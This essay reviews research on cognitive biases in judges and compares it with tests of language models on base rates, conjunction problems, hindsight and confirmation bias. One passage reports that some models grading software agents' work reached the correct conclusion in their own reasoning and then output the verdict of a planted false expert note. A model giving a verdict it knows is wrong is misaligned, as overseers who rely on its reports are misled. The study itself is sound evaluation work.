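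Greek judges therefore mostly deny using the shortcut, but they may not notice when they use it. In the dice experiment, most participants also said that the dice had made no difference. A high score is just as hard to interpret, because the judge could rely on memory more than others do or could be more honest about it. The questionnaire is thus better evidence of how judges see themselves than of how they decide. The judges agreed most, at 4.58, with a statement that an earlier, similar case with ample evidence makes a decision more straightforward. That sounds like availability, but the researchers' statistical analysis grouped it with anchoring.

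### The barrel and the base rate

There is far better evidence for a related error, base-rate neglect. People often judge probability by how well a case fits a type, a shortcut psychologists call representativeness, and ignore the base rate, which is how common the type is.

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, describe a test they gave to US federal magistrate judges in a survey published in 2001. In the test's scenario, a barrel came loose while workers were hoisting it into a warehouse, and it injured a passer-by. Inspectors found that a carelessly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time and a properly secured one 1% of the time, and that workers secure barrels carelessly once in 1,000 times. The judges had to say how likely it was that a worker's negligence had caused the accident.

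Out of 100,000 barrels, workers secure 100 carelessly, and 90 of those fall. They secure the other 99,900 properly, and 1% of those, or 999, also fall. Negligence therefore accounts for 90 of the 1,089 falls, or 8.3%. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The prior odds of negligence are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 90% ÷ 1% = 90, so the posterior odds are 90 to 999. A fall is strong evidence of negligence, but negligence is so rare that an innocent accident remains much more likely.

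The judges chose from four ranges. About 40% correctly picked 0 to 25%, and about 40% picked 76 to 100%. The second group apparently mistook the 90% chance of a fall after negligence for the chance of negligence after a fall, which is the prosecutor's fallacy again. Guthrie and colleagues note that fewer than 20% of doctors solved a nearly identical medical problem, though the doctors had to produce a figure, which is harder than picking a range.

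Courts also made this mistake under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which let them infer negligence from an accident if negligence would probably have led to such an accident. That reasoning leaves out how rare negligence is. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that the mistake persisted in case law for over a century until the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes summaries of US law, corrected it.

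The psychologist Jonathan Koehler argued in 1996 that researchers had overstated how often people ignore base rates. People do better when a problem gives counts, as in the barrel calculation above, than when it gives percentages. Judges are also sensitive to wording. In an experiment that Rachlinski and Wistrich describe, they reacted differently to a 0.1% chance of a forensic match than to a 1 in 1,000 chance.

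Guthrie and colleagues explain the barrel results by saying that judges mostly decide by intuition and only sometimes check it. They gave 252 Florida trial judges three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the first, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but only 28% of the judges got this right, and 175 of the 181 who got it wrong said 10 cents. Judges who solved the puzzle guessed, on average, that 65% of their colleagues would solve it too, while those who said 10 cents guessed 91%. They thought the puzzle was easier, so they had little reason to check their answer.

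### Knowing how things turned out

Judges usually hear about events after they have ended badly, and hindsight bias makes an outcome look more predictable once people know it. In the 2001 survey, judges read about a prisoner who had sued over poor medical care. The trial court dismissed his claim and, because he had lost a similar case before, barred him from suing again without permission. He appealed. The researchers told each judge one of three results of the appeal, chosen at random, and asked which result had been most likely on the facts.

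| Result the judges heard | Chose "lesser penalty" | Chose "penalty upheld" | Chose "penalty removed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser penalty (57 judges) | 38.6% | 40.4% | 21.1% |
| Penalty upheld (54 judges) | 7.4% | 81.5% | 11.1% |
| Penalty removed (54 judges) | 20.4% | 27.8% | 51.9% |

All three groups read the same facts, so the three rows should be roughly the same, and the percentages of judges who chose the result they had heard (38.6, 81.5 and 51.9) should add up to about 100, but they add up to 172. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because an appeal court's ruling is evidence of how such courts see the facts. But judges who heard that the court had upheld the penalty chose that result two to three times as often as judges in the other two groups did, which is a lot to infer from one ruling.

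The same researchers also found that judges resisted hindsight in one scenario, in which a police officer smelled what he took to be burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. One group of judges decided whether to allow a search of the trunk. Another group learned that the officer had searched without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that day, and decided whether a court could hear that evidence. In the first group, 23.9% thought the officer had sufficient grounds for a search, compared with 27.7% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

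Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the dense case law on searches forces judges to stop and think. The tasks also differed, since judges made a prediction in one and a legal ruling in the other. If detailed rules explain the result, hindsight should bias judges most in areas such as negligence, where the legal test is only whether someone acted reasonably. Hindsight could also make a conviction look inevitable to the judges who hear the appeal.

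### The case before

Judges often remember the previous case most easily. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied sequences of decisions by US asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. In all three groups, a decision one way made the next more likely to go the other way, for reasons unrelated to the merits.

Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that random outcomes even out over a short run. Their slides compare a typical imagined series of 21 coin flips, in which the same side never comes up more than twice in a row, with a real series that contains five heads in a row and later five tails in a row. A judge who has granted asylum three times in a row may feel that a refusal is due, although the fourth case is unrelated to the other three.

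The effect was stronger after longer streaks, when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time, and among decision-makers who were less experienced or did not strongly favour one answer. Chen and colleagues consider quotas and a wish to treat both sides fairly less consistent with the data, but they cannot completely rule out a contrast effect, where a strong application makes the next one look weaker.

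Juries have shown the opposite pattern. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2019) analysed more than 27,000 verdicts by over 900 juries at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, in the 18th and 19th centuries. Each jury decided a series of cases. After a guilty verdict, the chance of another guilty verdict rose by between 6.7% and 14.1%. The researchers allowed for some juries being harsher than others, so that difference does not explain the result.

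The jury finding fits availability, because jurors who have just convicted a thief can easily picture another guilty one. Other explanations also fit, such as jurors growing used to convicting. The asylum finding doesn't fit availability, since a judge who has just seen a genuine refugee should find the next applicant more believable. The settings differ too much to say why the effects run in opposite directions. Single judges decided the asylum cases under modern law, while groups of laymen decided the trials two centuries ago. A court therefore can't correct for the previous case by adding a fixed amount of leniency or severity without first finding out which way that case sways its own judges.

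### Parole before lunch

The Israeli parole study, from which newspapers concluded that hungry judges are harsh, also concerns the order of cases. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) examines it in detail. Danziger and colleagues analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days, at just under six minutes each. Breaks for a late breakfast and lunch divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings was about 65% at the start of a session, fell to nearly zero by its end, and returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues concluded that judges tire and fall back on refusal, the easier decision.

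That conclusion requires the order of cases to be random, and it was not. The panel tried to finish all the cases from one prison before each break, and it left prisoners without lawyers, who win less often, until last. Lawyers with several clients could choose which to present first, and may have started with the strongest case. Danziger and colleagues replied that their result held after they accounted for legal representation. But according to Chatziathanasiou, they did not report how much smaller the effect became, and they knew which prison each prisoner came from for only five of the 50 days.

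Time management could produce the same curve without hunger. Suppose a favourable ruling takes ten minutes and a refusal five. With eight minutes left before lunch, a judge who can tell from the thickness of the file that the next case will be long will postpone it. The last case before the break will then be a refusal, and the postponed case may be a favourable ruling just after it. The psychologist Andreas Glöckner simulated such a judge with 10,000 randomly ordered cases, 36% of them favourable, and a limit of 60 minutes per session. The share of favourable rulings fell steeply towards the end of each session, although the simulated judge never tired.

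The drop is also suspiciously large. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argues that if hunger had so strong an effect, society would fall into minor chaos every day just before noon. Tired judges may still decide worse than rested ones, but the parole data cannot show it. Writers who want more automation in courts often cite the study, since computers don't get hungry. Chatziathanasiou objects that the study makes judges look worse than the evidence supports, and so makes almost any machine look like an improvement.

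### Memory and frequency in models

A model that receives each case in a new session has no record of earlier cases, so three grants in a row cannot make it more likely to refuse the next. This protection disappears if a clerk pastes ten files into one conversation, or if the software keeps notes from earlier sessions, because the earlier rulings are then part of the input. A court would then have to test whether those rulings make the model less likely to rule the same way again, as with asylum judges, or more likely, as with the Old Bailey juries.

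Language models could still acquire something similar to availability in training, though this is conjecture. Newspapers write far more about a murder than about a thousand shopliftings, and law reports are full of disputed appeals, while routine guilty pleas leave little text behind. If a model's estimates of how common something is follow how often people write about it, the model will overestimate the same dramatic events as a newspaper reader. Researchers could check this by asking a model how often various crimes occur and comparing its errors with press coverage. The nearest evidence concerns word associations. Jhang cites a 2024 experiment by Chadimová and colleagues in which language models made fewer errors on a probability problem after the researchers replaced suggestive words with meaningless codes.

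Researchers have tested models directly for base-rate neglect and hindsight bias. Jhang wrote 24 new base-rate scenarios and put each question in a separate call, so that no answer could affect another. In one set, a test detects 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 1% of cases are true, a positive result means an 8.3% chance that the case is true, the same answer as in the barrel problem. All six model configurations, including the small Qwen3-8B, came so close to the right answers that Jhang dropped the formal tests.

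These problems stated their numbers clearly. In a small follow-up, Jhang put the numbers into four short stories, and Qwen3-8B's direct answers were off by about 30 percentage points on average and GPT-4o mini's by about 11. The test used only four stories and two small models, but a court file resembles the stories more than it does the original problems.

Jhang tested for hindsight bias using everyday situations with two possible outcomes. Some prompts revealed which outcome had occurred but told the model to set that knowledge aside and estimate the outcome's probability from the situation alone. With these prompts, GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the outcome slightly less likely than when they did not know it, the reverse of hindsight bias. When the prompt revealed the outcome without this instruction, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher than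 with it. The situations come from a public collection, so the models may have seen them in training. The judges in the appeal experiment had to choose between outcomes instead of estimating a percentage, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### The conjunction problem and a famous test

Two things together can never be more probable than either one. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 50%, the chance of rain and wind cannot be 60%. People often break this rule when the added detail makes a better story, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, published by Tversky and Kahneman in 1983, Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. When asked directly, 85% of students thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

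Judges make the same error. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a case about Dina, a Muslim employee who accused her employer of discrimination. Most judges thought it more likely that the employer had both actively recruited a diverse workforce and unlawfully discriminated against her than that either was true alone. Some may have read "discriminated against Dina" as "discriminated without recruiting a diverse workforce", in which case their ranking was logical. In court, though, the error would favour whichever side tells the more detailed story, even though each added detail makes a story less probable.

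Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev, the decision model that had moved only slightly with the dice, on a problem of this kind. Jev had to say whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. It was right in all 500 responses to the original version and wrong in all 500 responses to a version the researchers had adapted. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 94% to 95%, so a court that sent only low-confidence answers to a human would probably have missed these errors.

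The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios on different subjects, with different wording, and collected 500 responses to each. Jev was wrong in 54% of the 15,000 responses, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Its errors depended heavily on the scenario, as it was always right in eleven and always wrong in nine. It also did better when the combined statement came second (right 52% of the time) than when it came first (40%), and in two scenarios changing only the order took it from always wrong to always right.

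Human and model results on these problems look like this:

| Problem | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 28% of Florida judges right | Jev right in 500 of 500 |
| Time for 100 machines to make 100 widgets, if 5 make 5 in 5 minutes | 44% of Florida judges right | Jev right in 500 of 500 |
| Lily pads that double daily and fill a lake in 48 days: when is it half full? | 50% of Florida judges right | Jev right in 500 of 500 |
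| Conjunction, famous version | 85% of students wrong | Jev wrong in 0 of 500 |
| Conjunction, other versions | 58.5% of judgments wrong | GPT-5: 18.8% wrong; Jev: 54% wrong |

The judges worked out their own answers to the puzzles, while Jev picked from a list, which is easier. The human and GPT-5 figures in the last row come from a study by Imannezhad and colleagues that Jhang cites, and Jev answered different scenarios.

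Jev's results suggest that a model can pass a famous test because it has seen it before. The Linda problem has been in textbooks for decades, and a model that has read the question and its solution many times can answer correctly without applying the rule. Imperatrice and colleagues say that their results do not establish this. Jev also got all three of their adapted word puzzles right every time, so changing a familiar problem does not always make the model fail. Whatever the cause, Jev's perfect score on the famous version did not predict how it would do on the other versions.

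The same problem arises when testing a model with the experiments on judges. The barrel problem and its answer of 8.3% have been online for years, so a language model that answers correctly may be repeating the published answer. A court that wants to know whether a model can handle base rates should test it on many versions of the problem, with different barrels, percentages and answer orders.

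## Confirmation bias in judging guilt

Evidence in a trial arrives piece by piece, whereas the barrel problem supplies it all at once. By the third or fourth piece, a judge usually has an opinion about the defendant, which can change how the judge handles the rest. Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or weighing evidence in ways that support what one already believes. Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2018), who study the bias in Swedish criminal cases, describe it as partiality towards a hypothesis a person has already formed. The person need not want the hypothesis to be true. A judge with no stake in a case can lean towards guilt because the police file pointed that way, or towards innocence because the defendant first seemed innocent.

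Confirmation bias can enter when a judge decides which evidence to look for, how much each item is worth, and how strong the items are together. A judge who thinks from the start that a man committed a robbery might order a search of his flat but not question the bar owner who could confirm his alibi. She might decide that the street was too dark for the one witness who described someone else to have seen clearly. Or she might call the case overwhelming although she had rated every item in it as only moderately strong. A remedy for one step may do nothing for another. For example, calling more witnesses does not help a defendant if the judge discounts each of them.

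How much a judge controls the search for evidence depends on the legal system. In England and the United States, the parties' lawyers choose most of the evidence, while judges in much of continental Europe can order inquiries themselves.

### Looking for evidence

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason used a number puzzle to study how people look for evidence. He told 29 people that the series 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule. To find the rule, they proposed other series and were told whether each one obeyed it. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might try 8-10-12 and get a yes. But the rule was any three increasing numbers, so 8-10-12 would get a yes whether or not the guess was right. Trying 1-2-3, which doesn't fit the guess, would also get a yes and show that the guess was wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the six people who named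 the rule correctly at their first attempt had proposed 1.79 series that contradicted their guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the other 23.

For *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding* (Rassin, 2020), the Dutch legal psychologist Eric Rassin gave 105 criminal judges a ten-page file about a street assault. A man had made a remark about a young woman, her boyfriend had given a witty reply, and soon afterwards someone attacked the boyfriend from behind. The victim and his girlfriend picked out the suspect's photograph, two of the suspect's companions said he had been aggressive that evening, and he confessed. However, an eyewitness who had seen the attacker did not recognise the suspect.

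Fifty judges, chosen at random, read a mild version of this file and 55 read a harsh one. In the harsh version, the victim had permanent damage to his speech and memory instead of a mild, temporary memory loss. The suspect had a diagnosis of psychopathy, three earlier assaults on his record and the type of face people tend to distrust. The eyewitness's statement also came later in the file. Legally, none of these differences bears on whether the suspect did it, yet 62% of the judges with the harsh file convicted him, compared with 32% of those with the mild one.

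The judges could then request any of 18 further inquiries. People in earlier research had regarded nine of these as likely to confirm guilt, such as testing the victim's clothes for the suspect's DNA, and nine as likely to clear the suspect, such as checking whether the police had put pressure on him. The average numbers requested were:

| | Mild file | Harsh file | Judges who acquitted | Judges who convicted |
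|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 50 | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| Incriminating inquiries | 1.98 | 2.67 | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| Exonerating inquiries | 1.44 | 1.13 | 1.75 | 0.76 |

Judges requested more incriminating inquiries for the harsh file, but the difference in requests for exonerating inquiries could be due to chance. Rassin points out that confirmation bias in the strict sense requires a judge to have reached a conclusion first, so he also compared the judges by verdict. Judges who convicted asked for no more incriminating evidence than judges who acquitted, which does not fit the usual account well, but they asked for less than half as much exonerating evidence.

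Judges who convict may stop looking for reasons to doubt, but this result can't establish that, because Rassin assigned the files at random, not the verdicts. A judge who suspects that the police forced the confession has good reason both to acquit and to ask how they questioned the suspect. The randomised comparison is more informative. Of the judges with the mild file, 56% wanted to know whether the interrogation had been proper, compared with 33% of those with the harsh file. The worse injury and less trustworthy face in the harsh file did not make a proper interrogation less important.

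The label "incriminating" is also rough, because a DNA test can clear a suspect too. The test, which 66% of the judges with the mild file and 95% of those with the harsh one requested, accounts for about two fifths of the gap between the files. Suppose a guilty man would leave detectable DNA on the clothes seven times in ten, and an innocent man's DNA would turn up once in a hundred. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 70, and the absence of a match has one of about 0.3. The test is worth ordering whichever way the judge leans, so the judges with the mild file may have searched too little.

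Rassin also suggests that some one-sided searching may be deliberate. A judge who thinks that freeing a violent man is the worst possible mistake will look harder for proof against him. The experiment cannot settle this. It also changed several details at once, so it does not show which of them mattered. The judges never learned what their inquiries would have found, so one-sided searching may have had no effect on their verdicts. The sample was unusually good because the judges were attending a compulsory training day and 105 of the 111 who were asked agreed to take part, so the results don't depend on volunteers with an interest in psychology.

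Prosecutors' bias towards guilt may depend on the stage of the case. *From devil's advocate to crime fighter* (Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, 2019) reports an experiment in which 40 Swedish prosecutors read eight scenarios and either decided whether to arrest the suspect or learned what a colleague had decided. They then rated the suspect's statement and the evidence, decided whether to charge, and chose further inquiries. Their assessments were reasonably balanced until they pressed charges, then leaned more towards confirming guilt. Sixty students given the same task leaned towards guilt for arrested suspects at every stage, so experiments on students may overstate the bias in professionals. Prosecutors are supposed to argue for a conviction after charging, but the same prosecutor may also decide whether to follow up a late alibi.

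### What a discount does to the odds

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much misjudging one witness can change a judge's estimate of guilt. Suppose the evidence so far puts the odds of guilt at 4 to 1, or 80%. A new witness then says that the attacker was someone else. This testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, so the odds should fall to even, or 50%. A judge who already believes the defendant is guilty finds fault with the witness and treats the ratio as 1/2, so that judge's odds fall only to 2 to 1, or 67%.

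Neither figure is high enough for a conviction, but the difference persists as more evidence is added. If another item then points to guilt with a likelihood ratio of 10, the careful judge reaches odds of 10 to 1 (91%) and the biased judge reaches 20 to 1 (95%).

Mixed evidence makes the error grow. Suppose one witness's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 4 and another's has a ratio of 1/4. They cancel out, so a judge who starts at 4 to 1 odds of guilt should stay there. If the judge instead treats the incriminating ratio as 6 and the exonerating one as 1/2, the odds move to 12 to 1. A colleague who starts at 1 to 4 and makes the mirror-image mistakes moves to 1 to 12. The two judges now disagree more than they did before hearing the same evidence.

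### Reading a witness who does not fit

A German experiment published in 2022 tested whether legal professionals discount witnesses in this way. The 143 judges and prosecutors, mostly early in their careers, read a case that cast suspicion on the father of a severely injured victim. They then read the account of a witness who supported the suspicion. A second witness had heard the attacker. Half of the participants read that this witness recognised the father's voice, and the other half read that the voice had sounded much too young to be his. The witness and the circumstances were otherwise described identically.

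The participants rated the second witness from 1 to 9 on three measures: the reliability of the statement, the trustworthiness of the witness and the conditions for witnessing the crime. Only the ratings of the conditions differed between the groups. They were lower when the witness contradicted the suspicion, and the effect explained about 3% of the variation in the ratings. This is weak evidence, because a test of all three measures together found no significant difference, and with three independent measures there is a 14% chance that at least one will reach the usual threshold by luck.

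The researchers then repeated the experiment with 519 students. The average rating for the conditions was 4.87 when the witness contradicted the suspicion and 5.62 when the witness supported it, a gap too large to attribute to chance in a group of that size. Reliability ratings also differed slightly (6.11 against 6.38), but trustworthiness ratings again did not. Law students did no better than the others, and a second piece of incriminating evidence before the critical witness did not strengthen the effect. The bias is therefore probably real but small, at least for people who read a short file and have nothing at stake. The researchers warn that small distortions by police, experts and prosecutors may accumulate into tunnel vision over a whole case, which an experiment on a single witness cannot detect.

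### When doubting the witness is reasonable

Doubting a witness who contradicts strong evidence can be rational. If ten people say a shop was closed on Monday and one says it was open, the one is probably mistaken. So a lower rating for the witness in the German experiment may also be rational.

The reply is right that the judge can rate the witness as less reliable, but this does not justify discounting the testimony. Suppose 60% of witnesses like this one are accurate and the other 40% in effect toss a coin. An accurate witness never says "it wasn't him" about a guilty man, so the probability of hearing that statement is 20% if the defendant is guilty and 80% if he is innocent. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, as before. If the odds of guilt were 4 to 1 before the testimony, the judge should lower the probability that this witness is accurate from 60% to 37.5%.

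The judge makes a mistake if they then use the lower figure to work out how the testimony affects the odds of guilt, because this counts the earlier evidence twice. With 37.5% in place of 60%, the likelihood ratio becomes 5/11, and the odds of guilt end at about 1.8 to 1 instead of even. That is nearly the same as the discount to 1/2. A judge can therefore have a low opinion of the witness without being biased, but is biased if the testimony also changes their belief in guilt by less than it should.

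Detecting this bias doesn't require knowing who is guilty. Before the witness speaks, a judge at 80% should expect a 68% chance of hearing "it was him", which would raise the estimate to 94%, and a 32% chance of hearing "it wasn't him", which would lower it to 50%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 80%, the judge's starting estimate. A judge who expected the testimony to strengthen the case on average should already have a higher estimate. For the judge who stops at 67% after hearing "it wasn't him", the average is 85%, so even before anyone testifies, this judge's estimate can be expected to move towards guilt.

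*Martingale Score* (2025) turns this principle into a test for language models. The test compares the confidence a model expresses at the start of its answer with the confidence it expresses at the end, after it has reasoned or seen new evidence. If the starting confidence predicts the direction of the change, the model is entrenching its first position. The paper uses this measure partly because psychologists' tests of confirmation bias are tied to particular tasks and not very reliable. Researchers could test judges the same way by asking for an estimate of guilt after each witness, although writing down an early estimate might commit the judge to it.

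### Ordering detention and then deciding guilt

The German participants had no earlier decision of their own to defend, but a trial judge may have one. If the judge who ordered a suspect's detention also conducts the trial, an acquittal may look like an admission that the detention was a mistake.

The Swedish team that tested the prosecutors also gave 64 judges eight cases. In some, the judges decided whether to detain the suspect before trial, and in others they learned what a colleague had decided. They then rated the defendant's trustworthiness and the strength of the evidence, both item by item and as a whole, and decided whether the defendant was guilty.

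The judges found detained defendants less trustworthy, whoever had ordered the detention. When they had ordered it themselves, they also rated the incriminating items and the total evidence as stronger, and convicted more often, than when a colleague had. McKinney, in *How to hack a judge's brain with science* on the legal news site Legal Cheek, says they were almost three times more likely to convict. Journalists often describe odds ratios this way. If this figure is an odds ratio, a case with a 50% chance of conviction after a colleague's detention order would have about a 75% chance after the judge's own, which is one and a half times as high.

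The judges gave more weight to their own detention orders than to a colleague's, and the argument that doubt can be rational does not justify this. A judge's own order adds no information about the crime to what was already in the file. A colleague's order at least shows that someone else found the suspicion strong, so if either deserves extra weight, it is the colleague's.

The comparison is also weak because the two groups may have differed from the start. The judges who ordered detention had all found the file persuasive, whereas some of those told of a colleague's order would probably have released the suspect. The first group might therefore convict more often even if ordering detention changed nobody's mind. This difference could explain much of the gap if judges were divided over detention, but little of it if nearly all would have detained the same suspects. A fairer comparison would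 include every judge in both groups, whatever they decided or would have decided about detention. The detention decision did not affect how judges rated a new, ambiguous piece of evidence, so any bias seems limited to evidence that already pointed to guilt and to the weighing of the evidence as a whole.

### Remedies for judges

The Swedish researchers tested two remedies, a change of decision-maker and a more structured way of rating the evidence.

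| Remedy | Tested on | Rating of the total evidence | Decision on guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides on detention, another on guilt | 64 judges | Weaker | Fewer convictions |
| Rate each item separately before rating the total | 80 law students | Weaker | No detectable change |

They concluded that changing the decision-maker has more potential. That seems a fair guess, but they tested that remedy on judges and the other on students, and the selection problem above may exaggerate the benefit of a second judge. Rating each item separately did lower the students' rating of the total evidence, and a yes-or-no verdict can miss such a shift because it changes only in close cases.

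Using a second judge also costs money, and the new judge usually knows that the defendant is in custody. The Swedish judges trusted detained defendants less even when a colleague had detained them. To separate the detention decision from the trial completely, the court would have to keep it out of the trial file, which is difficult when the defendant arrives from jail.

Other remedies aim to change how the same judge reasons. Lawyers and psychologists have long advised investigators to think of an alternative scenario in which the suspect is innocent. Rassin reports that this advice has had only a limited effect, and suggests that judges write down both scenarios and note how well each piece of evidence fits each one. This method uses the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio without the numbers. It deals directly with the discounted witness, because the judge has to consider how probable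 the testimony would be if the defendant were guilty, rather than whether the witness seems convincing. Rassin thinks that actual ratios would be stricter still, but courts are not used to calculating the strength of evidence and have resisted the idea. He also mentions video games that reward players for seeking evidence against their own theory.

Courts can divide the work of judging forensic evidence. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes a process in which the expert reports a likelihood ratio and the judge or jury combines it with the prior odds. The expert should see only the case information that the forensic task requires. If a fingerprint examiner does not know that the suspect has confessed, the confession cannot influence how the examiner reads the print. Courts could try something similar with eyewitnesses. Someone who had not read the rest of the file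 could rate how well each witness was able to see or hear, before learning what the witness said. The German professionals showed the bias in this kind of rating.

### Language models on criminal cases

Few researchers have tested language models for confirmation bias on legal or investigative files, and nobody appears to have given a model the Dutch or Swedish cases. The two closest studies measure something related.

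The account of the facts in a criminal judgment mostly follows the prosecution, even when the court acquits. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested whether models rely too heavily on that account. They collected 3,412 South Korean acquittals. A judgment-prediction model that other researchers had trained partly on artificially written innocent cases predicted "guilty" for 82.93% of these defendants.

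Jeong and Lee then had a single small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, act as both judge and defence lawyer, without extra training. As the judge, it assessed in turn whether the act was an offence, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible for it. After each step, it argued the defence lawyer's side and then reconsidered its answer as the judge. This version wrongly predicted "guilty" for 16.69% of the defendants. A critic asked only to check the reasoning did not have the same effect.

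On a separate benchmark, adding the lawyer reduced false predictions of guilt from 53.21% to 10.71% but raised false predictions of innocence from 3.93% to 33.93%. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that shifts the line between guilty and not guilty without improving the reasoning itself. Whether the shift is worthwhile depends on how many defendants are innocent. If 100 of 1,000 are, these rates mean about 42 fewer wrongful convictions and 270 more wrongful acquittals, or between six and seven wrongful acquittals for each innocent person spared. A court that believes it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer would accept that.

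The models received a one-sided story and their answers followed it, which is not quite confirmation bias. Nothing shows that they reached a conclusion and then held to it despite contrary evidence. A closer test of confirmation bias would compare a model's answers on the same case file with and without an earlier ruling against the defendant.

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors with different backgrounds in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement by the defendant. For most models, 70% to 80% of the verdicts were the same either way. When the statement changed the verdict, it often hurt the defendant, and the average verdict became harsher in 15 of the 20 models. Wu compares the models whose verdicts stayed the same to human jurors who make up their minds early. But the statements that changed nothing may have deserved little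 weight, and the models did not have to give a verdict before reading the statement, so they had no earlier decision to stick to.

### A model's own earlier answer

It is easier to test whether a model sticks to its own decision than whether a judge does, because a researcher can delete the decision from the model's input. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then either reported the answer and accuracy of another, fictitious model or gave no advice. This prompt sometimes showed the model's first answer and sometimes hid it.

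The main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, it changed 85.0% of the time with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. The model had given the same first answers in both conditions, so this comparison avoids the selection problem in the Swedish experiment. Seeing the first answer made the model more confident, although it added no information about the city.

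However, the model did not discount contrary evidence. With its first answer hidden, it moved 2.58 times as far in response to opposing advice as Bayes' rule would justify. A model like this might overreact to the exonerating witness's testimony, whereas the biased judge underreacts. Facts about cities are very different from evidence of guilt, and these models are now old, but the method would work on a criminal file. A court that uses a model for both detention and trial could start a new session for the trial and leave out the detention ruling, which would reproduce the change of decision-maker in the Swedish experiment at almost no expense.

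### How models search and weigh

Jhaveri and colleagues repeated Wason's number puzzle on eleven language models, with a variety of hidden rules.

| | People in Wason's experiment | Eleven language models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden rules | One: any three increasing numbers | 16 different rules, 80 games per model |
| Limit | 45 minutes | 45 turns |
| Found the rule | 21 of 29 (72%) | 6% to 73% of games, depending on the model |
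| Contradicting tests for each fitting one | 1.79 (right first time), 0.24 (wrong first time) | 0.14 to 0.72 |

Every model preferred tests that fitted its current guess, and models that did so less tended to find the rule more often. The rules were harder and more varied than Wason's, so the success rates of people and models are not directly comparable. Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions that psychologists developed for people. One was to try a series opposite to the last one in some respect, and the other was to look for two complementary rules at once. In the six models that reason at length before they answer, the instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. In the five that answer directly, the first instruction raised it from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%. Advice to consider the opposite may therefore work better on models than it has on investigators,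 though, as with anchoring, it may not work on every model.

A model that finds the right evidence can still give the wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on checking whether software agents had completed their tasks, and let them open files and run tests. When the prompt included a false note saying that an expert had already judged the work a failure or a success, up to 40% of the previously correct verdicts changed. Some models failed to seek enough evidence and stopped investigating at the first sign that supported the note. Others invented support for it. Two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, mostly failed to weigh the evidence properly. In 67% to 75% of their harmful changes, they investigated and reached the correct conclusion in their own reasoning, then gave the verdict in the note.

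Short questions don't reveal this weakness. *The Bias is in the Details* tested confirmation bias with everyday scenarios, such as whether to ask for flu medicine after a doctor has mentioned a possible throat infection. The small models phi-4 and Phi-3.5-mini gave the biased answer only about 1% of the time, although Phi-3.5-mini did badly on several other biases. None of the questions resembled a case file that includes a colleague's ruling.

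## The order of the evidence and early verdicts

A judge who discounts whatever contradicts an early opinion should give extra weight to the evidence heard first, which is called a primacy effect. When researchers vary the order of the evidence, however, people usually give extra weight to what they heard last, which is called a recency effect. Either effect is an error if the order carries no information.

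### Six Polish cases in two orders

Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, tested 40 criminal judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence lawyers and 40 people without legal training in Poland. The researchers wrote summaries of six real criminal cases, each with an incriminating and an exonerating part. In the incriminating part of one case, police officers found a car in a ditch, saw Krzysztof B. climbing out, smelled alcohol and heard him say that he had been driving. In the exonerating part, a friend testified that he himself had driven the car into the ditch and left after an argument, and a builder had seen Krzysztof get into the passenger seat.

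Every participant read both parts of every case, but the researchers varied which part came last. They also varied whether participants rated the defendant's guilt only at the end or also after the first part. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty).

Ratings were higher when the incriminating part came last. The gap was about 14% of the scale for judges, 12% for prosecutors, 8% for defence lawyers and 21% for people without legal training. The differences between groups could be due to chance, but with only 18 prosecutors and 22 defence lawyers, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It shows that judges are not immune to the effect, but does not rule out that legal training offers some protection.

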